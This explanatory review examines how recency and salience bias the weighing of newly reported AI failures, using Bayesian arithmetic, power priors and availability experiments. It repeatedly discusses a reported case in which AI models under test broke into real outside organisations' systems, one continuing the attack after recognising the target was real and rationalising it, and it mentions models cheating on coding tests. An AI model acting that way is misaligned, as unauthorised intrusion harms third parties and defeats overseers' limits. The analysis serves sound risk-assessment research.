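# Recency and salience effects in the safety assessment of newly reported AI failures

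## The question, the terms and the kinds of evidence

A safety assessment of an AI system is a judgement of how likely the system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Developers make these assessments before they release a model, and regulators, independent evaluators and outside experts make them too. All of them rely partly on reports of failures, which arrive unevenly. A long quiet period may be followed by a widely covered failure, such as a break-in. People tend to give extra weight to what they heard last, which psychologists call a recency effect, and to what stands out, which is a salience effect. It is much less clear how far this holds for people who assess AI systems. They might give a striking failure too much weight, too little, or about the right amount.

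Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. It had searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which this happened. An assessor who already has months of test results on one of those models, nearly all of them reassuring, could respond by raising the estimate of how often the model will attack something it should leave alone. The assessor could instead keep that estimate and raise the estimate of the damage. Another response would be to conclude that the old tests measured less than everyone thought, which would weaken every reassuring result. Or the assessor could blame the test setup, since the machines had an internet connection when they should not have, and change nothing about the assessment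 of the model.

### Terms

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, describe what a careful *safety assessment* contains. Borrowing a method from nuclear power and aerospace, they ask the assessor to place each risk in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, and to write down the supporting evidence and assumptions. For example, an assessor might judge that a coding agent will wipe a customer's files in between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 sessions, at a cost of thousands of dollars each time. The bands are often an order of magnitude wide, so a report that justifies doubling an estimate may still leave it in the same band. A report that disproves a written assumption can change the assessment more, because other estimates may rest on the same assumption.

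An *incident* is one event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit that people had set for it, such as a model under test publishing a malicious software package on the open internet. Catalogues define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares several definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes alleged harms and near harms, while the AIAAIC repository, another catalogue, includes events that could cause harm, but only if they have become public. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) distinguishes an incident, which leads to harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly do so. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* describes more than 18 months of expert deliberation over such definitions. If a model escapes its test environment but affects nothing outside it, one catalogue could therefore list the escape as an incident and another as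 a hazard, so comparing their totals would be misleading.

A *report* is one account of an incident, such as a newspaper article or a developer's blog post, and one incident can have dozens of reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that articles about the same incident often appear days, months or even years after it, so a reader who sees five articles over a few months may have learned of only one incident. *Whose Risks Count?* counts one harmful event or continuous episode as one incident, including any later lawsuits, fines and investigations. How to count incidents is partly a convention, even for people who have the transcripts. Anthropic counted its six runs as three incidents because four of the runs hit the same organisation.

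A *recency effect* is giving evidence extra weight because it came last, when the order is uninformative. For example, an evaluator might read ten test logs in random order and let the tenth decide the verdict. *Salience* is how strongly something draws attention, through vividness, novelty or publicity. A chatbot's threat to a user is more salient than a small fall in a benchmark score. *Availability* is a mental shortcut in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. An assessor uses it when they conclude that break-ins are more common than billing errors because they can name four break-ins and no billing errors. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on bias in language models, summarises the older psychology: Slovic and colleagues (1982) linked the shortcut to overestimates of memorable hazards such as plane crashes and homicides, and Schwarz and colleagues (1991)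 showed that the feeling of easy recall matters in addition to what people recall. A famous failure can stay easy to recall for years, so salience may keep distorting estimates long after the failure is no longer recent.

*Exposure* is the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened, which in the July disclosure was 141,006 runs. The *base rate* is how often something happens in the whole group from which a case comes, which on those figures is about one run in 23,500. The base rate depends heavily on which group is chosen. When Anthropic later rebuilt elements of the incidents as an artificial test, with an automated auditor trying to provoke bad behaviour, one model took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and an assessor who has heard only one will form a very different picture depending on which one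 it was.

*Diagnostic value* is how well a piece of evidence separates one explanation from its rivals. The likelihood ratio measures this by comparing the probability of the evidence under each explanation. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) describes the limiting case of an attack that works nine times in ten on safe and unsafe models alike. Its success may look alarming, but it doesn't help the tester determine whether the model is safe.

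### Disproportionate to what?

Saying that a new failure got disproportionate weight requires some idea of the right weight. Three standards are available, and they can give different results for the same case.

Probability theory supplies one standard. It determines how far belief should move, given how likely the evidence would be if the system were dangerous and how likely if it were not. The results can be counterintuitive. Suppose an assessor has run 520 test prompts and wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 100 or at half that rate. On Kaur's figures, a single harmful answer favours the lower rate by roughly seven to one, because the higher rate would be expected to produce about five. If the two candidate rates are instead 1 in 10,000 and half that, the same single failure nearly doubles the odds on the higher rate, while no failures would have shifted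 them by less than 3%. So there is no general answer to whether one failure should outweigh months of clean tests. This standard is hard to apply because somebody has to supply the probabilities, and Kaur calls the underlying rates for chemical, biological and nuclear harms contested and largely unmeasured.

An experimenter can avoid that difficulty by comparing groups of assessors. Half the assessors read about the break-in first and the clean test results second, and the other half read them in reverse order. Alternatively, one group reads about a failure in a front-page story and another reads the same facts in a line of a table. If the groups reach different estimates, the experimenter can conclude, without knowing the true risk, that order or publicity affected them. But the comparison doesn't show which group came closer to the truth, and it doesn't detect overreaction if both groups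 overreact equally. Comparing reading orders also works only when the order of the evidence is uninformative. If the developer retrained the model between the clean tests and the break-in, the later evidence should count for more. Giving older evidence less weight because the system or its use has changed is called *discounting*, and to an observer it can look just like a recency effect.

The third standard is what later investigation shows. In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model under test). In September, after closer reading and re-run tests, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models had said they believed, and it described the behaviour as misaligned. By this standard, the July assessment gave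 the failures too little weight as evidence about the models.

Later investigation is probably the most persuasive standard to a general audience, but hindsight bias can distort judgments based on it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) cites research in which even trained judges showed this bias, the tendency to think an outcome was foreseeable once one knows it. Someone who blamed misalignment in July after reading only a headline would look prescient if an investigation confirmed it in September, but would still have weighed the evidence badly. Investigators also choose which failures to follow up. If they mostly choose famous ones, the standard will be missing for obscure ones, where checking for neglect matters most.

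### Overweighting, misplaced attention and explaining away

In the strict sense, an assessor overweights a failure when they believe it is more common, or stronger evidence about the system, than it is. Misplaced attention is an error in how they allocate effort. An assessor can know that break-ins are rare and still spend the whole quarter's testing budget on them, while a less striking fault in the same product does more harm every week. Better estimates of failure rates would correct overweighting but might not correct misplaced attention.

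Assessors also need a standard for allocating attention. Frequency alone is not enough, since a rare failure may deserve most of the budget if it is bad enough. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the risk-management standard ISO 31000, which advises ranking risks by likelihood-weighted impact and dividing effort in proportion to expected harm. An update can concern severity in particular. In its September reassessment, for example, Anthropic said the incidents had changed its view of how bad the consequences of known failings could be, but denied that they revealed a new kind of failing.

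Saeri and colleagues also supply some of the closest evidence on what AI risk experts attend to. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. Experts rated the severity of risks within their own fields, and everyone separately picked the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th among concerns but 20th by severity. Competitive dynamics, meaning developers or states racing each other, tied for the highest severity score but was not among the five most frequent concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may explain part of the difference, at least for risks outside an expert's own field, or that experts care about things the severity scale leaves out. The rankings may also differ simply because different people answered the two questions. Drama alone doesn't easily explain the concern about overreliance, which is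 hardly a dramatic risk.

Expert votes also influence priorities in security work. OWASP, a software-security organisation, publishes a ranked list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models, and companies use it to decide which risks to control or test for. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares that ranking with a collection of public incident descriptions. This check is sensible but limited, because publicity may have shaped both the experts' votes and the public record of incidents.

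The opposite error is to explain a new failure away, by attributing it to a cause and leaving the estimate of the system's safety unchanged. Leaving the estimate unchanged is right only if a safe model in the same position would have failed just as often, because the failure is then not evidence against the model. By this test, the misconfigured connection in the incidents disclosed in July explains why the models could reach the internet. It does much less to explain why one of them continued the attack after recognising that its target was a real company. Anthropic's first account, in July, already included the awkward detail that the model had rationalised the company as part of the exercise in two of the four runs. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so haste may explain its mild reading of the incidents as well as bias does.

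Several writers expect developers to be prone to this error. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, be reviewed by outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws, partly to counter biases inside the team that wrote the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) likewise expects external review to counter confirmation bias and conflicted incentives. These are reasonable expectations rather than measurements. A related mistake is to discount a failure because many other results were clean. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that a risk is not necessarily low just because a red team, a group that deliberately searches for faults, did not find it.

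The errors can also occur together. A team might decide that a break-in is not evidence about its model and, in the same week, assign all its staff to sealing the test network.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Probability theory can show how much weight a report should get once someone supplies the inputs, but it cannot show what assessors do. Laboratory experiments can establish cause by randomising order and vividness, though their volunteers often have little at stake. Surveys and records of decisions from before and after a striking event capture real choices, but other things also changed in the meantime. Incident databases hold thousands of real failures but usually don't count the occasions when nothing went wrong, so assessors cannot calculate the failure rates they need. Investigations of single cases can show what a failure depended on for one model in one setting, especially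 through *re-run tests*, in which investigators repeat the situation many times, often with one detail changed. Trials of weighing methods can show whether a checklist or a formal rule improves anyone's judgement. Much of the strongest work comes from medicine, insurance and drug safety, and it applies imperfectly to AI. For example, developers replace their models every few months, whereas a drug remains the same molecule.

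Few studies directly examine professional AI safety assessors, and none from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown them a new failure and measured how far their estimates moved. Some studies have suitable participants but address a different question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, including safety researchers, on how arguments, rather than incidents, shift their views. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) had experts estimate how much AI helps attackers and found signs that some may be consistently over- or under-confident, which concerns their general calibration rather than their response to a new failure. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets, 15 of them PhD students, about how they define and test for harm.

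Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, studied a task closer to safety assessment. They asked 21 people familiar with AI to use past incidents to judge the risks of a new product, as an assessor does on hearing that a competitor's model has failed. The participants wanted to compare more than the products' technology, and their comments led Tang and colleagues to add 13 features for comparison, including existing safeguards and which vulnerable groups a failure would affect. But the participants were not professional assessors, and the study did not test whether a recent or famous incident swayed them more than an old one.

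Before-and-after data on experts are also thin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 60% of newcomers to the subject raised their risk estimates at a Harvard event, while the self-described experts who changed their estimates all lowered them. That event was a discussion rather than a reported AI failure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* provides a usable measurement of expert opinion from before Anthropic disclosed the break-ins in July 2026. It surveyed a standing panel of experts between 19 May and 10 June, and the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Asking the same panel the same question again would show how far expert opinion moved over the summer, but not how much of the movement was due to news of the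 break-ins. No such repeat appears to have come out by early December.

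## Theory: how much one new report should change an assessment

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious tendency, say to attack systems it has orders to leave alone. Then a damaging transcript surfaces in which the model does exactly that. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs such updates, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

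odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose such a transcript would surface with probability 0.8 if the model has the tendency and 0.2 if it doesn't, perhaps because testers can sometimes trick even a well-behaved model into one bad run. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9 and the probability from 10% to 4/13, or about 31%. The assessor should still think the model probably lacks the tendency.

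Where an assessor should end up depends heavily on where they began. After the same transcript, an assessor who began at 1% should end at about 4%, and one who began at 50% should end at 80%. They may argue about what the transcript proves even though they agree on the likelihood ratio and differ only in their starting probabilities. The starting probability is not always obvious, because it depends on the comparison group. The statistician I. J. Good notes that the initial probability that an accused person is guilty is far smaller if one regards them as a random person in the world than if one knows they live in the village where the crime happened. For a model, the comparison group could be all language models, or only those that the same developer trained in the same way.

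*Weight of Evidence* recommends working with the logarithm of the ratio, which Good calls the weight of evidence. Multiplying ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so an assessor can add up the weights, with evidence against the hypothesis counting as negative. Turing's unit was the deciban, a tenth of a base-10 logarithmic unit, so a ratio of 10 is 10 decibans and a ratio of 4 is about 6. Good thought one deciban, a ratio of about 5 to 4, was roughly the smallest weight that human judgement can perceive.

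Good's example of a loaded die also shows how evidence from clean tests accumulates. The loaded die lands on six one time in three, and a fair die one time in six. Each six therefore doubles the odds that the die is loaded, while any other result multiplies them by 4/5. In decibans, a six adds about 3 and any other result subtracts about 1, so three throws without a six cancel one six. Similarly, a thousand clean test runs may provide a lot of evidence about a rare failure, even though a single run provides very little.

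### How the report came to light

The same transcript, word for word, would be weaker evidence if a team had found it by running thousands of automated conversations, with a prize for the worst result, than if a user had stumbled on it. A search that wide might turn up such a transcript with probability 0.95 if the model has the tendency and 0.8 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio would drop to about 1.2, and the estimate would rise from 10% to only about 12%, rather than 31%. The weight of evidence would be about 0.7 decibans, which is below Good's limit of what people can perceive. An assessor who reads only the transcript doesn't learn how it was found, which determines most of its weight.

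An empty search is also evidence. On the figures above, finding no transcript has a likelihood ratio of one quarter in both cases (0.2 against 0.8 for the ordinary route, and 0.05 against 0.2 for the wide search), so the estimate should fall from 10% to about 3%. Widening the search made a hit almost uninformative but left a miss as informative as before. Turing proved that the likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis averages exactly 1, which helps to check such figures. If some possible results raise the odds, others must lower them. An assessor who would raise the estimate on seeing a bad transcript but leave it unchanged after an empty search has made a mistake.

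Wide searches are still worth running because they can produce a count. Suppose a model with the tendency misbehaves in one run in 1,000, and a model without it in one run in 10,000. In a search of 500 runs, the chance of at least one bad run is 39% for the first model and 5% for the second, so finding at least one has a likelihood ratio of about 8. In a search of 50,000 runs, the chance is above 99% for both, so finding at least one is almost no evidence of the tendency. However, the searchers should expect around 50 bad runs from the first model and around 5 from the second, so the number they find will separate the two hypotheses almost perfectly. A report preserves this information if it gives the number of bad runs and the total number of runs, as Anthropic's July disclosure did, but not if it prints only the worst transcript.

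People also choose which findings to pass on. Drug regulators worry mostly about companies selecting favourable results. In draft guidance of January 2026 on Bayesian methods in drug trials, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks companies that want to reuse earlier results to show that they did not simply pick the most flattering studies. The same worry applies to AI developers who publish evaluations that found no problems. Journalists and rival companies probably select failures instead, since a transcript in which nothing goes wrong isn't newsworthy.

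### Many reports of one event

Suppose sixteen news outlets write about the transcript. If an assessor gave each article a likelihood ratio of 4 and multiplied the ratios together, the result would be 4 to the power of 16, about 4.3 billion, and the 10% estimate would become near certainty. This calculation wrongly treats the articles as independent. The assessor can add weights of evidence only if each one is measured given everything already counted. The reporters are all reading the same transcript, so once the first article is out, the other fifteen are about equally likely to follow whether or not the model has the tendency. Each of those fifteen therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and a weight close to zero, and all sixteen articles together add about 6 decibans rather than 96.

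A later article can still add evidence if its writer did new work, such as getting the full logs or finding a second affected company. Heavy coverage may also be weak evidence that the event was severe, if editors tend to ignore minor events. How much a later article should change an assessment therefore depends heavily on how incident databases group articles into incidents.

Most real cases fall between full independence and plain repetition. For example, sixteen teams might test a model separately but with the same published set of prompts and the same AI grader to judge the answers. If the prompts are misleading or the grader is harsh, all sixteen will err together. A common way to allow for this is to calculate an effective number of reports:

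effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of reports and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones.

| Correlation between errors | 16 reports are worth | 100 reports are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| 0.36 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a slight correlation between reports limits how much evidence they provide together. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1, even 1,000 reports are worth no more than ten independent ones. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which concerns false positives that generative AI produces in science, applies this limit to collections of impressive cases that all come from the same generator and the same analysis. The formula is exact for certain simple statistical models and approximate elsewhere. Clemen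 and Winkler (1985) showed the general result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*: a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They described the upper limits as "remarkably low".

The 0.36 in the table comes from *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated product labelling for online shops. It is the average correlation between the errors of the study's 21 AI judges. By the formula, the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and still 0.34 between judges from different families. Labelling products differs greatly from judging whether a transcript shows misalignment, so the figure may not carry over. But AI graders now read a large share of safety transcripts, and their errors are unlikely to be independent.

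Unanimity is especially misleading when errors are correlated, because advisers are then more likely to all be wrong at once, and the reader sees only that they agree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong together about once in twenty million questions. The rate rises to about once in 2,000 with a moderate correlation of 0.2 in the simulation's underlying variables, and to about once in 66 with a correlation of 0.5.

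Dependence between reports also reduces the weight of good news. Forty clean evaluations that all use the same benchmark may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones, so one independent failure outweighs them more easily than it would outweigh forty independent evaluations. An assessor who corrects for repetition only in the bad reports will be too optimistic.

### When newer evidence should count for more

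Suppose an evaluator runs a model 1,100 times and sees five failures. If each run has the same chance p of failing and no run affects another, the probability of any particular sequence with five failures is p⁵(1 − p)¹⁰⁹⁵, wherever the failures fall. A failure in the last run therefore has the same weight as one in the first. Statisticians call such runs exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, one would consider every ordering of them equally likely. Good suggests that jurors and others who hear evidence in sequence imagine it had arrived in a different order. If the order carries no information but the imagined change alters the verdict, the verdict shows a recency effect or its opposite.

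Sometimes the order of the failures is evidence that the failure rate has changed. Suppose two of the five failures came in the first 1,000 runs and three in the next 100. If the rate were constant, three or more of the five would fall in those last 100 runs less than 1% of the time. If the evaluator also knows that the developer replaced the model after run 1,000, a change is quite plausible, and the last 100 runs should count for more because they come from the model now in use.

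The age of a test result matters only as a sign that the model or its use may have changed since. The FDA's list of factors that affect how relevant earlier trial data are to a new drug trial includes how recent the data are, how similar the patients are, differences in measurement, and changes in standard care over time. By the same logic, a six-month-old test of the current model may deserve more weight than a two-week-old test of its predecessor. An old test of the current model may deserve less weight if users have since given the model access to their email.

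The usual tool for partial trust is the power prior, which the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000. The assessor raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1, and then combines it with the new data in the ordinary way. For failure counts this is simple. Two failures in 1,000 old runs have a likelihood proportional to p²(1 − p)⁹⁹⁸. Raising that to the power a has the same effect as having seen 2a failures in 1,000a runs. With three failures in 100 runs of the new model, and leaving aside the small influence of whatever the assessor believed before any data, the estimate is

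failure rate = (3 + 2a) / (100 + 1,000a)

At full weight (a = 1) this gives 5 in 1,100, or about 0.45%. At one tenth it gives 3.2 in 200, or 1.6%. At zero, when the assessor ignores the old model altogether, it gives 3%. The estimates differ by a factor of more than six depending on a, which the assessor has to choose because it isn't in the data. Raising the estimate from 0.2% to 3%, or only to 0.45%, could be reasonable, depending on how much the assessor believes the model has changed. But ignoring the old data makes the 3% estimate imprecise, because three failures in 100 runs are compatible with true rates from about 0.6% to 8.5% (a 95% confidence interval).

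### Choosing the discount before the results arrive

The discount matters so much that an assessor who sets it after seeing the new results can reach almost any conclusion, for example by dismissing the old tests as obsolete because the three failures are alarming, or by treating them as fully relevant in order to release the model. The FDA advises drug companies to specify and justify their discounting method in the trial protocol, and says it can help to settle the details before seeing the results of the earlier trials whose data they plan to use. It also asks them to state the effective sample size, which is the number of new patients the old data will count for, and to show how the conclusions change under other reasonable choices. An AI developer could do the same on the day it replaces a model, by writing down that the 1,000 old runs will count as, say, 100 new ones.

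Where would the 100 come from? Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the discount that gives the best average predictions of the new data:

a = d / (2 × N × D + d)

N is the number of old runs, and d is the number of quantities the assessor wants to estimate, which is 1 for a single failure rate. D measures how much the old and new systems differ. It is the average weight of evidence, in natural logarithms, that one run of the old system provides for distinguishing its failure rate from the new system's. If the systems are identical, D is zero and the old data count in full.

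To use the formula, the assessor has to guess the size of the change. Suppose the old model fails in 0.2% of runs. If the assessor thinks the retraining could plausibly have raised this to 0.4%, D is about 0.0006 and the discount is about 0.45. If a rise to 1% seems plausible, D is about 0.0048 and the discount is about 0.09, close to the one tenth in the example above. The 1,000 old runs would then count as about 94 new ones. More old data would hardly help, because under the formula the old runs can never count as more than d/(2D) new ones, which is about 104 here, even if the old model had run a million times. Reznik derived the general formula for large samples, so it is only a rough guide when failures are this rare.

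The discount also doesn't need to be exact. Reznik calculates that using twice the best discount reduces predictive accuracy very little, so a guess at D that is right to within an order of magnitude is usually good enough. But giving full weight to a large old dataset from a very different system leads to far worse predictions than having no old data. Reznik also shows that it is better to discount all the old data than to keep a small part at full weight and drop the rest, which is a reason to avoid the common habit of looking only at last month's tests.

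A developer could also base the discount on its past models. If it has released six, it could check how much failure rates changed from each to the next and use the typical change to set the discount. *ANPP* (2024), which extends the power prior to several old datasets, describes work that derives a guide value in roughly this way, from the variation between studies. The assessor can also give each old dataset its own discount, as *From priors to performance* (2026) describes. For instance, the discount could be mild for an earlier version of the same model and severe for a model with a different design.

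The new results can instead determine the discount, by a rule chosen in advance. The FDA calls this dynamic discounting and notes that it protects against old data that turn out to conflict with the new. One simple version starts with a probability that the old data still apply. For example, it might give a 50% chance that the new model has the same failure rate as the old one, and a 50% chance that its rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Three failures in 100 runs would lower the probability that the old data apply from 50% to about 36%, while no failures would raise it to about 99%. Because the rule would have worked in the developer's favour if the results had been good, it is not just an excuse to discount the old data after bad results.

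Such rules have a known bias, though. Pawel, Aust and Held (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, showed that when a statistician estimates the discount in a power prior from the data, more data will push it towards zero if old and new data conflict, but not all the way to one if they agree. Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved the same for a wider class of models. Reznik regards the fall to zero as correct, because a value near zero can still leave a useful amount of information from a very large dataset, but the failure to reach one as a genuine loss. An assessor who uses an automatic rule will therefore tend to undervalue a long clean record even when nothing has changed.

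These methods come from drug trials, where the typical problem is to reuse results from adults in a trial on children. The same mathematics applies to AI when the tests stay the same but the model changes. But drug companies often have biological reasons to expect similar effects in children, and nobody yet has an equally good theory of how retraining affects a model's rare failures.

### A first failure of a new kind

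The discounts above apply to failures that assessors were already counting. A failure they had believed practically impossible can justify a much larger change in their assessment, partly because little evidence exists about rare events. Suppose an assessor starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, and then sees 1,000 clean runs. The estimated chance of failure on the next run is about 0.1%, and one failure doubles it. If the assessor had instead seen 100 failures in 10,000 runs, one more would raise the estimate of about 1% by only about a hundredth of its value, even if it did just as much harm.

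The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that accidents differ in what they signal. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can change energy policy for decades, because people take it as a warning that experts do not have the technology under control. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody but had enormous consequences for the American nuclear industry. Slovic was describing how people react, and such reactions can be excessive, but it is not foolish to care more about what an accident reveals than about how many people it hurt.

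Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide arithmetic that shows when such a reaction is justified. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives only the chance if its own argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

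If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe does happen, the argument was almost certainly flawed, with odds of about a thousand to one. One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and papers are retracted only for flaws that are serious and noticeable.

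For example, a developer might argue that its models cannot reach outside systems during tests because the test machines have no internet connection, and put the risk of a break-in at one in a million per year. An assessor thinks the argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, and that a break-in would have a 10% chance per year if it is. The assessor's own estimate is therefore about 0.5% per year. If a break-in then happens, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the argument was flawed from 5% to more than 99.9%. Unless somebody fixes the flaw, the estimated risk for the following year is about 10%, so in this case one event justifies a twentyfold increase.

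Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because nearly any alternative is higher. They agree that in general doubt could do either. They also respond to the objection that their method leads to despair, since any argument might be flawed, by noting that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that everything fails together. For a test network, the second argument might rest on a monitor that cuts off any machine sending unexpected traffic, as long as the monitor doesn't depend on the same configuration file.

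All of this applies only if the assessment had excluded the failure. Almost any event is the first of its kind if described in enough detail, and journalists have good reason to describe events that way. A more reliable test than novelty is whether the failure contradicts an assumption that the assessor had written down or that the estimate plainly needed. If assessors expected a model to cheat in about 2% of runs, a report that it cheated on a coding test may not surprise them, even if the public finds the method new and amusing.

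### Belief and action

The calculations so far concern what an assessor should believe, but deciding what to do also depends on the stakes. Suppose a pause in deployment would cost $10 million and would certainly prevent a loss of $1 billion if the model has the tendency. Pausing has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of the tendency is above 1%. If the pause would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold is 2%. An assessor can therefore be right to pause deployment even when they think the model is very likely safe.

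A change of decision is therefore weak evidence of how far beliefs moved. If the threshold for pausing is 11%, the weak transcript from the wide search rightly turns a release into a pause, even though it moves the estimate only from 10% to 12%. Outsiders could mistake this for panic over one transcript. If the threshold is 1%, however, the developer should already have paused at 10%, before anybody had seen the transcript. A developer that pauses only when the story breaks may then be responding to publicity, or belatedly noticing an estimate that it should have acted on months before. Telling these cases apart requires knowing both the developer's estimate and its threshold, and developers seldom publish either.

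The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before one can safely ignore it. He borrows a comparison between hospitals and courts from Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Both can do this while judging the evidence correctly. For AI that might threaten the human species, Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude guide to tolerable risk. Its rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights would set an upper limit far below the risks in the examples here.

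Price also discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had warned that seals could fail in the cold, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, who took part in the inquiry, NASA's engineers put the chance of a catastrophic failure at about 1 in 100 launches. Management told the inquiry that it was aiming for 1 in 100,000. The two groups disagreed about how likely a failure was, as well as about how cautious to be. But with seven lives at stake, even someone who thought the warning was probably wrong might have waited for a warmer day, because a delay would have done little harm by comparison.

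A sufficiently terrible imagined loss could justify stopping anything, however unlikely that loss is. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price accepts that the worry is reasonable and says any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, but adds that experts give AI disasters probabilities that are far from tiny. This answers the objection better for AI as a whole than for a single report. An assessor with a low threshold will sometimes stop good models over weak transcripts, and the calculation should include the harm from those false alarms.

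A short pause can also be worthwhile because it gives the assessor time to learn more. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, as estimated by the person making it. When getting the information takes time or money, the assessor has to ask whether it could change the decision. Suppose the estimate is 12%, the threshold for withholding the model is 5%, and a further test would multiply the odds by either 4 or 1/4. A bad result would raise the estimate to about 35% and a good one would lower it to about 3%, so the test could settle whether to release the model. If the threshold were 1%, neither result would bring the estimate below it, and the money would be better spent on a stronger test or on fixing the model.

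## Laboratory experiments on recent and vivid evidence

Laboratory experiments can test whether order or vividness affects people's estimates when it should not, often using questions to which the experimenters know the right answer. The volunteers have mostly been students judging word lists, gambles or invented companies, so the results are better evidence of general tendencies than of how large an effect to expect in a safety team.

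### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman introduced the idea of availability in *Availability* (1973) and tested it in ten studies. In their best-known test, they asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Words that begin with K come to mind more easily than words with K in third place, but all five letters are more common in third place. Most people (105 of the 152) chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate for each letter was that it appeared first twice as often as third. Paying people for accurate answers did not help.

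Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of famous AI failures. Volunteers heard the names of 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 volunteers who then judged which sex had more names on the list, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other volunteers tried to recall the names, and on average remembered 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. An assessor who has read about 19 notorious break-ins and 20 obscure billing errors could likewise conclude that there were more break-ins, even after giving every case equal attention.

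The result for letters has replicated only weakly. When Ebersole et al. (2016) repeated the experiment with 3,088 people, 52% chose first place for most of the letters, compared with 69% in the original. The effect fell from 0.82 standard deviations to 0.09, although it was about 0.5 when people estimated the ratio instead of choosing a position. The choice of letters may explain part of the original result. Most English consonants are more common in first place, and Tversky and Kahneman picked five of the eight exceptions, so anyone who relied on the general rule would have done badly.

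Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, tested a wider range of letters, in German, and compared how often each appears as the first and second letter of words. They measured how many words people could produce with each letter in each position, and how quickly. If people had judged by either measure, they would have said that hardly any letter appears more often in second position than in first. Their estimates instead followed the true frequencies fairly well, except that they overestimated low frequencies and underestimated high ones.

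The experiment with famous names has replicated somewhat better, but the size of the effect has varied in later studies. Among Canadian undergraduates, it was 0.78 standard deviations in one set of experiments and 0.14 in another.

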